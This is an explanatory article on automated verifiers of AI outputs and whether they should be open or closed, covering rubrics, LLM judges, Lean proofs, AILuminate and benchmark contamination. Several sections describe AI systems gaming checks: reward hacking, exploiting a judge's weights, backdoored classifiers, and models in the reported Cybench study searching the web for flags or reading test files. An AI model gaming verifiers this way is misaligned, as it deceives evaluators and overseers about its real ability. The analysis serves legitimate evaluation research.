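# Openness and gaming in automated checks on AI outputs

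## What an automated verifier is, and what opening one means

An automated verifier is a program that takes an AI system's output, such as a piece of code, an answer to a medical question or a mathematical proof, and returns a verdict or a score. The result may be pass or fail, safe or unsafe, or a number between 0 and 1. A verifier is also called a "grader" or a "judge", as in *Judges*, an introductory web page on the behaviour of language models. The AI system whose outputs the verifier checks is called the policy model. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each and shifts towards the kinds that score well.

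Companies and researchers use verifiers because people cannot read everything that AI systems produce. A verifier can supply the scores in training, compute a model's result on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), or block harmful replies before they reach users. Its verdict always substitutes for a judgement that is harder to obtain, and the two can diverge. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, found this problem in benchmark scores, training rewards and safety metrics, where the numbers can improve while the qualities they are meant to measure remain uncertain. So anyone who relies on a verifier has reason to ask how good it is, and whether outsiders can find out without looking inside it.

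### Six kinds of verifier

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with those the test author expected. For a function meant to sort a list, the suite may run it on twenty lists and approve it if all twenty come back in order. Passing every public test is necessary but not sufficient for correctness, as *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out, so a failure is usually stronger evidence than a pass. How many incorrect programs pass depends on the tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that measured success rates on HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, fell by up to 28.9% when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold.

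A proof checker does a similar job for mathematics, with far more rigour. In Lean, a language for writing theorems and proofs, a small core program called the kernel checks every step. But someone first has to translate the question into Lean. If a textbook asks about all positive integers and the translator writes "natural numbers", the Lean version also includes zero, which changes the question. The kernel's guarantee covers only the formal statement, as Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman stress in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026). Their audit of five collections of Lean problems produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a mechanical demonstration of the fault.

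Much of what people want from AI systems has no test suite and no proof. A language-model judge fills the gap: developers give a capable model the output and a rubric, a written list of criteria, and ask which criteria the output meets. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, has a rubric by physicians for each conversation, with a weight on every criterion and negative weights for faults. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) sets out how the judge's yes-or-no verdicts become one score:

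score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking how long the symptoms have lasted, and −4 for stating a wrong dose. A reply that advises emergency care, asks nothing and gets the dose wrong scores (5 − 4) ÷ 8, or 0.125.

A reward model has no written criteria. To build one, developers show people pairs of replies, such as two drafts of a letter of complaint, record which draft each person prefers, and train a neural network to give the preferred kind a higher score. Whatever standard those people applied is stored only in the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, recommends checking with code wherever the task allows it, on the grounds that a learned scorer is an approximation with gaps.

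A safety classifier sorts prompts or replies into safe and unsafe. If a user asks for help with a burglary and the reply provides it, the classifier should return "unsafe". Some classifiers receive their standard for what is safe as text. In the experiments in *CourtGuard* (2026), the prompt for gpt-oss-safeguard, a model specialised for such rulings, contained a detailed written safety policy followed by the exchange to be judged.

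A retrieval-based fact-checker checks a claim against its grounding sources, the documents or databases it relies on. Given the claim that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, it searches those sources for a relevant passage and decides whether the passage supports the date. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists database lookup among the automatic checks that can supply training scores, along with unit tests and proof checking. If the database is wrong about a claim, the verdict will be wrong too, even if the rest of the checker works well.

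All of these can make two kinds of error. The false-accept rate is the share of bad outputs that a verifier approves (papers call it the false-positive rate), and the false-reject rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects. On MATH-500, a benchmark of mathematics problems, one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey measured a false-reject rate of 10.4% and no false accepts for a checker that compares final answers by fixed rules. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Models can also be strict, however. Another study in the survey found a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

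### The parts, and who may see them

A verifier has several parts, which its owner can publish or withhold separately. These are the rubric or written policy; the code that runs the check, including the prompt for any language model; the weights of that model; the grounding sources; the test items, meaning the particular inputs and expected results; and the records of past verdicts. Not every verifier has all of them. A proof checker, for example, has no rubric, and a reward model has little besides weights. The parts may also have different owners. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) used HealthBench's physician-written rubrics as extra information in training, while GPT-4.1, a closed model from OpenAI, gave the verdicts.

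Knowing one piece of a verifier may reveal little about the rest. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that also gives credit for each fault avoided and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values. With the same rubric and verdicts, the medical reply above scores 5 ÷ 12, or about 0.42, under that formula. A reader who had the rubric and the verdicts but not the code could not tell which score the policy model had received.

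The same researchers separate errors by the judge from faults in the rubric. They collected 53,447 cases in which a judge used for training marked a criterion as met and a panel of three stronger models all disagreed. In 36% of these cases, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some of them. Records of past verdicts could reveal this tendency, but the text of a rubric would not. Even when a model was trained with a strong judge, evaluators using the rubric preferred the trained model, while evaluators without it preferred the original. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics rewarded completeness without penalizing other failings, such as factual errors. A careful reader of the rubrics might notice such a fault without access to the judge's weights.

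Each piece can also be disclosed to some people and not others. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), the law professors Cofone and Strandburg discuss systems that decide on matters such as loans and jobs. They argue that a regulator has to decide what to disclose, when, to whom and on what legal grounds, rather than simply whether to disclose. They distinguish between the public, the people being assessed and commercial competitors, and add auditors, expert agencies and courts, which can review information on the public's behalf. They think some facts, especially error rates, can be disclosed to everyone without helping anyone game the system.

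The audiences that matter most for a verifier are the public, an auditor, and the policy model together with its developer. A company might publish its rubric, let an auditor examine the weights and test items under a confidentiality agreement, and show the policy model none of these. It might also put the rubric in the policy model's prompt and never publish it. But any developer can read a published rubric and train a model on it, so a published rubric can reach policy models even if the publisher doesn't want it to.

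*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) grades an auditor's access using terms from software testing. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see verdicts. Grey-box access adds some intermediate information, such as the probability a judge assigned to "pass". With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the code, the weights and the internal activations, which are the values a network computes between input and output. Casper and colleagues treat documentation, training data and the results of the owner's own tests separately, as "outside-the-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car; an auditor with the weights can also inspect every component.

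These grades of access form a continuum. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, number them for a neural network: level 0 is the output alone, level 1 adds raw scores or probabilities, level 2 adds the activations of the last hidden layer, and each further level adds the layer before it, back to the first. The scale covers only the model, not the rubric or the grounding sources. An auditor may have all of those and still have only black-box access to the judge that applies them.

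### Gaming and honest improvement

Gaming a verifier means passing it without doing what it is meant to check. When this happens during training, researchers call it reward hacking. A model can do this without intending to, and even without seeing the verifier, because training reinforces whatever passes.

Adapting to a verifier is not always gaming. Cofone and Strandburg exclude two kinds of adaptation from their definition: using knowledge of a system to become better qualified, and using it to avoid an unjustified refusal. For example, a policy model that is asked to write a sorting program improves if it learns to handle empty lists because the test suite contains one. If it writes correct answers in a notation that the checker can read, it avoids a false rejection. But it is gaming the verifier if its program recognises the test inputs and returns stored results without sorting anything.

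Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, put the distinction into formal terms. Their example is a company that screens programmers partly by their contributions to open-source software. Applicants notice and contribute more. If contributing makes people better programmers, both the verdict and the true skill rise, and that is improvement. If skill leads to contributions but contributions do not build skill, only the verdict rises, and that is gaming. For a population, they define the improvement that a decision rule brings about as

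I = (average true quality after people respond to the rule) − (average true quality before)

The rule encourages improvement if I is above zero, and gaming otherwise. Older work in this field assumed that adaptation leaves true quality unchanged. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) drops that assumption.

Under this definition, telling gaming from improvement requires knowing an output's true quality, which is what the verifier was supposed to measure. Detecting gaming therefore requires a second, better check and a decision about what counts as quality. Gupta and Joshi observe that a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a proper pass if the verifier is meant to check answers, but a false accept if it is meant to check reasoning.

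### How an unchanged verifier gets worse

How far to trust a verifier's approvals depends on the share of answers that are right as well as on the verifier's error rates. Suppose a policy model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right, and the verifier has a 5% false-accept rate and a 10% false-reject rate. It approves 630 of the right answers and 15 of the 300 wrong ones, so 2.3% of its 645 approvals are wrong.

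If the wrong answers shift to a form that the verifier accepts 60% of the time, it approves 180 of them, and 22% of its approvals are wrong, though nobody has altered the verifier. Harder questions can also increase the share of approvals that are wrong, without any gaming. If only 300 of the 1,000 answers are right and both error rates stay the same, more than a tenth of the approvals are wrong.

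| Situation | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 right, 300 wrong | 630 | 15 | 2.3% |
| 300 right, 700 wrong, same error rates | 270 | 35 | 11.5% |
| 700 right, 300 wrong, wrong answers in the favoured form | 630 | 180 | 22.2% |

The verifier could have had this weakness from the start, hidden by a reassuring 5% error rate. If 15 of the original 300 wrong answers already had the favoured form, and the verifier passed 9 of those and 6 of the other 285, the total would still be 15 false accepts, or 5%. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which occur regardless of what an answer looks like, from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer. A policy model can learn to exploit only the systematic errors, by producing answers with that property.

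A verifier's error rates can change a lot even when no model is training against it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had language models judge one another's answers to problems with known solutions, without showing the judges the solutions. Strong models' mistakes were harder to catch than weak models' mistakes. According to figures that Gupta and Joshi draw from this work, a verifier's false-accept rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 32% to 83% as the answering model grew stronger. A false-accept rate therefore describes a verifier on a particular stream of outputs, and any measurement of it also carries sampling error.

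People disagree about what outsiders need to see before they trust a verifier. Some argue that tests from outside miss too much, so outsiders need to see the verifier's internals and sources. Casper and colleagues make a similar argument about audits of AI systems in general. Others argue that verifiers should stay closed because disclosure helps policy models get undeserved approval. Even Cofone and Strandburg, who criticize secrecy, accept that if people could game a check once they knew how it worked, keeping it secret is sometimes the best society can do. A third group would keep the verifier closed and have auditors judge it by its verdicts on inputs they choose. This position builds on the argument of Cen and Alur, who consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit, though not always enough.

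## The case for open verifiers

Supporters of open verifiers hold that nobody should rely on a check whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued in detail that black-box audits, which test only a system's inputs and outputs, are not enough. At that time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading AI systems could do little more than submit inputs and read the replies. Some companies opposed giving them more access. While lobbying on the draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021, for example, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues called the claim unsubstantiated and feared that black-box audits would become the regulatory norm. They wrote about AI systems in general, but their argument also covers language-model judges, reward models and most safety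 classifiers, because these are neural networks too.

### What tests from outside miss

A verifier can receive far more outputs than anyone could test, so an auditor with black-box access has to guess which ones matter, and failures that nobody thought to look for stay hidden. For example, a safety classifier could have a backdoor, a hidden rule that only a rare trigger activates. The classifier could pass every standard test and still approve anything that contains the trigger. Tests can show that a failure exists, but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can rule failures out.

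Black-box access also prevents the auditor from testing the parts of a check separately. Suppose a safety check consists of a keyword filter followed by a language model. If the filter catches all the auditor's crude test cases, the auditor learns nothing about the language model, which may be the only defence against subtler cases.

The results can also mislead. Casper and colleagues note that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. A verifier's owner who knows the test items can game the auditor by changing the verifier's behaviour on those items without fixing the fault.

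The reasons that language models give for their decisions tend not to match the process that produced them, so an auditor who asks a judge to explain its verdicts may not learn how it reached them. Varying the input and watching how the verdict changes also often fails to identify the real cause. Even if the auditor finds a fault, black-box access offers little help in repairing it. The owner can train the verifier on the failed examples, but this may leave the cause in place. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of some language models by training them further on a few harmful examples.

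An auditor with the weights can calculate how each small change in an input would move the verdict, and so search for failures in a promising direction instead of blindly. The activations can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. From outside, an auditor can only look for a pattern in the replies, but an auditor with the activations can train a simple classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its replies to the user's politics. The same method could test whether a judge's activations reveal which company's model wrote an answer.

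Secrecy may also protect a system less than its owner expects. Several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who had developed them on an open model and then found that they worked on the closed ones too.

Casper and colleagues base this argument on a survey of methods, not on an experiment comparing what auditors found with different levels of access. They want auditors to have access, with safeguards against leaks, rather than full openness, and they consider such access necessary but not sufficient. They warn that a poor audit can do harm by creating unearned trust in the system. The argument for showing a verifier to a wider public needs a further premise about the people who decide what stays secret.

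### Secrecy and the owner's interests

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when an agent acts for a principal who cannot see how well the agent is doing the job. Cofone and Strandburg argue that anyone who runs an automated system for consequential decisions is in this sense an agent of the public, which sees the decisions but not the compromises behind them.

This gives the owner room to act selfishly at two points. While designing the system, the owner can save effort or work only on the errors that people will notice. Cofone and Strandburg's example is PredPol, a crime-prediction program that had between 99.4% and 99.9% false positives, depending on the type of crime. Police departments complain if such a program misses a crime, but the people it wrongly flags have no say. Later, when someone asks for disclosure, the owner would bear the resulting embarrassment, legal risk and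 competition, while others would get most of the benefit. An owner who has cut corners therefore has a strong incentive to warn about gaming, whether or not the danger is real.

AI developers who grade their own models face a similar temptation, since every false accept makes the model look better. Customers can't easily correct for this. Cofone and Strandburg compare decision systems to what economists call credence goods, whose quality buyers find hard to judge even after using them.

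They also think that disclosure leads to gaming less often than owners suggest. Nearly every decision system relies on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its owner really wants to know. Disclosure seriously increases the risk of gaming only if four conditions hold together:

- The proxy is imperfect enough to leave room for gaming.
- The disclosed facts concern something that the people or systems under assessment can change.
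- Changing it is worth the cost.
- The change raises the score without raising true quality.

Cofone and Strandburg use a system's error profile to tell sound warnings about gaming from excuses. For a verifier, this profile is its false-accept and false-reject rates, broken down by group. The breakdown matters because a system that errs in 10% of all cases might be 97% accurate for one group and 65% accurate for another. For a judge, the groups could be languages or the companies whose models it grades.

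If both error rates are low, gaming is rarely a good reason for secrecy. For example, a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service can publish a rule requiring five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, because hardly anyone without that devotion would put in the time. A rule requiring a single stint of ten hours would be easy to game, but it would be a poor measure of devotion even if nobody gamed it. Secrecy can still be justified when people can easily change the sign that an accurate check relies on. Police may identify gang members very accurately by watching a secret hideout, until the gang learns of the surveillance and moves.

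If both error rates are high, gaming matters little. The system already rejects so many deserving cases that people who adapt to it may well be correcting its mistakes. Cofone and Strandburg would almost always disclose such a system, so that the public can ask why anyone uses it.

Secrecy has a plausible case only when the proxy is of moderate quality. Such a proxy is loose enough to game, but the same looseness lets people overturn unjustified refusals, so the owner should have to explain why gaming is the more likely result. The kind of error the proxy makes more often is a clue to whether that explanation is credible. Gaming produces undeserved approvals, so an owner who already tolerates many of them can hardly cite it as a reason for secrecy. The argument is more credible if undeserved approvals are rare and unjustified refusals are common, because the owner has evidently tried to keep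 the undeserving out.

### The test applied to a language-model judge

Gupta and Joshi's survey includes a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Cofone and Strandburg leave the boundaries between high, moderate and low quality to judgement. A verifier that accepts a third of wrong answers is clearly not of high quality, but this one also accepts about five out of six correct answers, so "moderate" seems fair. An owner who refused to publish its prompt for fear of gaming would have a concern worth considering.

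The details weaken that owner's case, though. The false-accept rate is twice the false-reject rate, which suggests that undeserved approvals were not the owner's main worry. The checker that compares final answers by fixed rules also had lower rates of both errors, and Cofone and Strandburg would ask why the owner had not used it. The owner may have had a good reason, since fixed rules work only if the final answer has a standard form and someone has supplied a key. They cannot grade an essay or a piece of medical advice.

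The test fits a pass-or-fail verifier well, but it was made for systems that judge people, and policy models differ from people in relevant ways. Zhou and colleagues found that a verifier's false-accept rate can rise steeply as the answering model grows stronger, so the same verifier can be of moderate quality for one policy model and low quality for another. Its owner would have to publish a separate error profile for each model and keep the profiles up to date.

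The effort that gaming requires is a bigger difficulty. Five years of volunteering is a lot of effort for a job application, whereas a policy model in training can produce thousands of answers and shift towards whatever scores well. The condition that gaming be worth the effort will therefore often hold. This also weakens the claim that gaming matters little when the proxy is low-quality. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so if high-scoring wrong answers are easier to produce than right ones, the policy model will drift towards them. A sensible developer would not train on such a judge, even if it were kept secret.

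### Lean, a fully open check

Lean, a language whose kernel checks mathematical proofs step by step, is about as open as a verifier can be. Its rules and kernel code are public, and anyone with a proof can rerun the check.

Publication does no harm here because the check is sound, which means that it accepts a proof only if the proof really does establish the statement:

if the kernel accepts proof *p* of statement *S*, then *S* follows from the axioms

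This holds for every *p*, including one written by someone who has studied the kernel for years. People who know the rules can write valid proofs more easily, but they still can't get an invalid one accepted, because none would pass. In Cofone and Strandburg's terms, the proxy can't be gamed.

The kernel is still a program and can have bugs. With public rules, other people can write their own checkers and compare the results. After OpenAI published a Lean proof about matrix multiplication in November 2026, a small group rebuilt it and ran two separate checkers over its 95,910 declarations, as described in Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026). Both checkers accepted the proof, so a false proof could have passed only if a bug affected both.

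Openness can also reveal that no check took place. In a forum thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a reader inspected a public Lean project on P versus NP, a famous question in computer science. The reader found that the file Lean was supposed to build was empty, so Lean had checked nothing.

The formal statement may still not express what its author meant. Ken Ono and Jujian Zhang of the company Axiom Math explain, in an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026), that their AI system produces one file with the statement of a problem and another with the proof. The kernel can check the second file, but a person has to read the first. AI agents found and formalised the proofs in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), but its human author checked the main Lean definitions and statements and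 published a list of the places where they differ in form from the text. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' audit of Lean benchmarks, with its 398 demonstrated faults, shows that such reading is necessary.

### The Aaronson-Ambainis proof

A proof from November 2026 illustrates both the strength of an open check and its limits. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured that certain polynomials always have an influential variable. The polynomials take a string of bits as input and have values between 0 and 1. The influence of bit *i* is the average, over all inputs, of a squared change:

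influence of bit *i* = average of (value − value with bit *i* flipped)²

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example polynomial 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃. Flipping bit 4 always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Bit 3 has an influence of 0.01. According to the conjecture, if no term multiplies more than *d* bits and the polynomial's variance is at least ε, some bit has an influence of at least (ε/*d*)^*C*. The constant *C* does not depend on the number of bits. Aaronson and Ambainis had shown that this would rule out exponential quantum speed-ups for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, where speed is measured by how many times a computer must read its input.

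Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a start-up, ran its own research system on a non-public Anthropic model. On the third day the system had a complete proof, with *C* = 22, and Lean accepted it. Turturean (2026) recounts in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* that further work reduced *C* to 11 and then to 7, and that Lean accepted both improvements. So an AI system worked to satisfy a completely public verifier, and each time the result was a stronger theorem. Outsiders could trust the proof even though they could not inspect the model.

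They did need to inspect the statement. Turturean quotes the original conjecture and states his own result in the same terms, so the two are easy to compare. One check is whether *C* is independent of the number of bits. If the Lean translation had let *C* grow with that number, the kernel would have accepted a short proof of a much weaker statement, because some bit always has an influence of at least 4ε divided by the number of bits.

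The Lean proof covers the theorem about polynomials. The theorem's consequence for quantum computers depends on a conventional argument that Aaronson and Ambainis published in 2014. No proof checker can prevent people from misreading a theorem, either. One computer scientist told his 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, objected that the proof rules out only one kind of speed-up, which he and Ambainis had never expected to exist.

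An earlier attempt shows what the machine check added. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a 19-page proof, and Aaronson (2019) reported it in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* before he had studied it carefully. Keller and Klein later withdrew the proof. In 2026 Aaronson again wrote before he had understood the new proof, but this time he could give two reasons for believing it: Lean had certified it, and human experts had gone through it and understood it.

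Four of those experts published a guide to its main ideas, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). On 10 November, the date on the guide, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) presented a shorter proof in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*. Their proof borrows only a special case of one of Turturean's inequalities. They needed the published proof for this, not just a certificate.

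Some proofs are too long for people to check by reading. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). People who accept the proof because Lean checked it are relying on Lean's kernel and the formal statement of the theorem, both of which they can examine.

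### Checks that fall short of proof

The best objection to open verifiers is that most verifiers, unlike Lean, are imperfect proxies. Lean can safely be open because it is sound, and its soundness does not come from openness. If a judge passes a third of wrong answers, publishing its prompt or weights could make those answers easier to find. A developer with the weights could also get bad outputs approved by using the methods that Casper and colleagues recommend to auditors. Cofone and Strandburg, too, allow for secrecy where a proxy that is both accurate and hard to game would cost too much.

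They reply that the owner should first try to improve the proxy. The charity that asked for ten hours of volunteering would do better to ask for five years than to hide its rule, because its choices would be more accurate and it would have nothing to hide. Developers of verifiers can often do something similar for part of a task. If a medical reply has to state a dose, a program can compare the number with a reference table, and only the rest of the reply needs a judge. An owner who still wants secrecy should have to explain why no equally good check would still work once published. Even then, the owner could publish the parts that nobody can exploit and show the others to an oversight body.

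This reply is convincing where a better check exists and is practical to use, as in much of mathematics and some of programming. It is weaker for qualities such as tact or good medical judgement, which nobody knows how to measure in a way that resists gaming. For those qualities, the arguments above support inspection by independent auditors more strongly than publication. The case for publishing a judge depends on how many more bad answers it would approve once policy models and their developers could read it.

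## The case for closed verifiers

Supporters of closed verifiers expect publication to let many more bad answers through. They argue that a verifier measures an imperfect proxy for the quality people care about, and that anyone who can read the verifier can see where the proxy fails. A strong optimiser, such as a policy model in training or a developer who wants a high score, will then exploit those failures.

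Few people dispute the first step in the case for closed verifiers, which is that AI outputs can pass automated checks without being good enough to use. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, the research organisation METR (2026) asked four open-source maintainers to review AI-written patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected many of the patches.

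The second step is easiest to see with a test suite. Someone who reads the tests for a sorting program and finds no empty list among them knows that a program can mishandle empty lists and still pass. A judge's weights are harder to read, but a developer who has them can run a private copy as often as they like. If a judge accepts each wrong answer with an independent probability *a*, the chance that at least one of *n* wrong answers passes is

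1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*

If a judge accepts 5% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, someone who submits 50 wrong answers has a 92% chance of getting at least one accepted. The owner of a closed judge can limit the number of submissions and notice when someone sends many variants of the same answer. Nobody can limit or monitor submissions to a copy that runs on someone else's computer.

The third step doesn't require a dishonest developer, because training data gathered from the web may include published test items. Measuring how much a policy model gains from access to a verifier's decision rule requires experiments. An owner who has to decide before the results are in has a reason to keep the verifier secret for now, because publication can't be undone.

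### What MLCommons publishes and what it withholds

Few verifier owners keep everything secret. MLCommons, a non-profit industry association, has published some parts of its safety benchmark AILuminate and withheld others. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which tests how general-purpose chatbots respond to prompts that invite dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable replies. Each test is one prompt and one reply.

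An assessment standard defines 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, privacy, and suicide and self-harm, and which replies are acceptable in each. For example, a chatbot may describe violent crimes but may not enable, encourage or endorse them. For medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, a reply passes if it includes a suitable disclaimer, even if the advice is wrong. Because the standard is public, anyone can see that a good grade is not evidence that a chatbot gives accurate medical advice.

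MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool, one for practice and one for official grading, with 1,000 prompts per category in each. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks for harmful content directly, and others imitate a user who knows a little about AI safety and gives a misleading excuse, but none represent an expert attacker.

An ensemble of language models then classifies every reply as violating the standard or not. Using several models reduces the risk that one evaluator will favour its own developer's systems. Some are open safety classifiers that MLCommons trained further for this task, and others are general-purpose models with specially written prompts. For the extra training, three human raters labelled each chatbot reply to a practice prompt, and the majority label was used.

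The grade depends mainly on a comparison with a reference system:

relative score = (chatbot's share of violating replies) ÷ (reference system's share)

The reference share is the worse result of the two best-scoring small models with fairly open weights. If that share is 2% and a chatbot's is 0.8%, the chatbot's relative score is 0.4, which earns "Very Good". The cutoff for that grade is 0.5, and a score of 3 or more is "Poor". "Excellent" requires violations in at most 0.1% of all replies, regardless of the reference share.

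| Part of AILuminate | Public | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment standard | All of it | Nothing |
| Software and grading | ModelBench, the program that runs the test, and the grading formula | The combining rule listed under the ensemble |
| Practice prompts | 10% | The other 90%, available on request |
| Official prompts | None | All 12,000, and a reserve for replacing them |
| Evaluator ensemble | Its general design | The exact models, their training data and the rule for combining their verdicts |

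MLCommons keeps the official prompts confidential so that developers cannot tune their chatbots to those prompts. It publishes a sample of the practice prompts to show what the test covers.

Its reason for hiding the ensemble is different. A developer with a copy could place it between the chatbot and the user and block every reply it flagged. The chatbot would then get a perfect score. It might be safer than before, since many of the blocked replies would be harmful. But violations that the ensemble fails to recognise would still reach users, and because the test uses the same ensemble, the score would not show how many there were.

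A developer could also game the assessment standard by looking up its hazard categories and training a chatbot to refuse all questions about them, including harmless ones. MLCommons deals with this through rules rather than secrecy. It discourages methods that raise the score without a matching gain in safety, and developers who use them risk exclusion.

The ensemble's errors make the case for hiding it more credible by Cofone and Strandburg's test, which is whether the owner already tolerates undeserved approvals. MLCommons designed the ensemble to let as few violating replies through as possible, so it wrongly flags many acceptable ones. This choice has considerable drawbacks. Ghosh and colleagues consider evaluator error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and the margin of error around a chatbot's result can span several grades. The reference system is subject to the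 same bias, which reduces the effect on grades. But outsiders cannot examine the ensemble to find out which acceptable replies it tends to flag.

### Test items in training data

The best evidence for keeping test items secret comes from benchmarks with public test items. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of contamination, which occurs when test material gets into a model's training data.

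In the earlier one, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, examined 31 open models on GSM8K and MATH, two collections of mathematics problems. They measured how often a model could predict the next few words of a problem and its solution, first in the original wording and then in a paraphrase:

relative drop = (accuracy on original − accuracy on paraphrase) ÷ (accuracy on original)

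In one worked example, accuracy falls from 38.47% to 21.52%, a relative drop of 44%. Both collections have a training set, which developers may use, and a test set. If the drop is much larger on the training set than on the test set, the model has probably trained on the training set. About half of the models showed signs of this.

That figure is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it mostly concerns problems that developers were free to use. Comparisons are still unfair if developers don't disclose that use. There was also some evidence that test problems had leaked. Qwen-1.8B, a small model, correctly completed every sampled passage in 25 problems from the MATH test set.

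The second study shows how leaked test problems inflate scores. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With up to 10 copies, the models scored about as badly as with none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the scores fell back to almost zero. The models had memorized the solutions rather than become better at mathematics.

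The largest model tested had 344 million parameters, far fewer than leading models have, so the thresholds may not carry over. Two of the findings also have opposite implications for larger systems. Larger models gained more from a given number of copies, but further training on fresh text diluted the advantage.

The problem also occurs outside the laboratory, in recent public models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training. Researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after the answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval this way, each with its reference solution, and in one case copied a spelling mistake from the original. Its average over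 20 benchmarks was 85.2, the highest of the four. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest of the four. This correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those problems without having seen them.

The same experiment also provides some support for open verifiers. On the same public benchmarks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base lost 1.3. Publication makes contamination possible, but the amount varies greatly between developers, and some evidently avoid most of it.

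Withholding tests from a model while it works does not guarantee that they stay secret either. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated what appeared to be requirements of the hidden tests in 9 of 63 tasks, although they were not in the instructions or anything else it had seen during the task. The previous version, Kimi K3, did so in one. The tests could have leaked at any point between the people who wrote them and the people who trained the model. One possible route is the evaluation itself. Trask and colleagues point out that an evaluator who tests a model through the company's own interface gives the company the prompts in plain text, and they propose running the evaluation in a secure enclave instead.

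### Answers that a model can look up

A model with web access can find published answers during the test, even if its training data never included them. Kouremetis and three colleagues at the security company Dreadnode measured how often this happens on Cybench, a benchmark built from hacking competitions. In each challenge, a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system or crack a code to obtain a secret string called the flag. The verifier checks only whether the flag is correct. Since the competitions are over, many participants' solutions are on the web.

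In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 23 challenges each, with web search and no instruction against cheating. The models passed 210 times, and 78 of those passes (37.1%) involved cheating. GPT-5.4 cheated in eight of its ten passes. All but one model cheated at least once. Including failed attempts, there were 167 cases of cheating. In 161 of them, the model searched the web for solutions or flags, and in the other six it looked for the flag in the test's own files.

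Some models evidently looked up answers they could have worked out. The researchers counted a search as cheating if the query named the challenge or the competition, even when they could not confirm that the model had downloaded a solution. When they told the models not to cheat, the average share of challenges solved cleanly rose from 26.1% to 36.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean passes to 20. With one run per challenge, a difference of four challenges or fewer could be chance, but this one is much larger.

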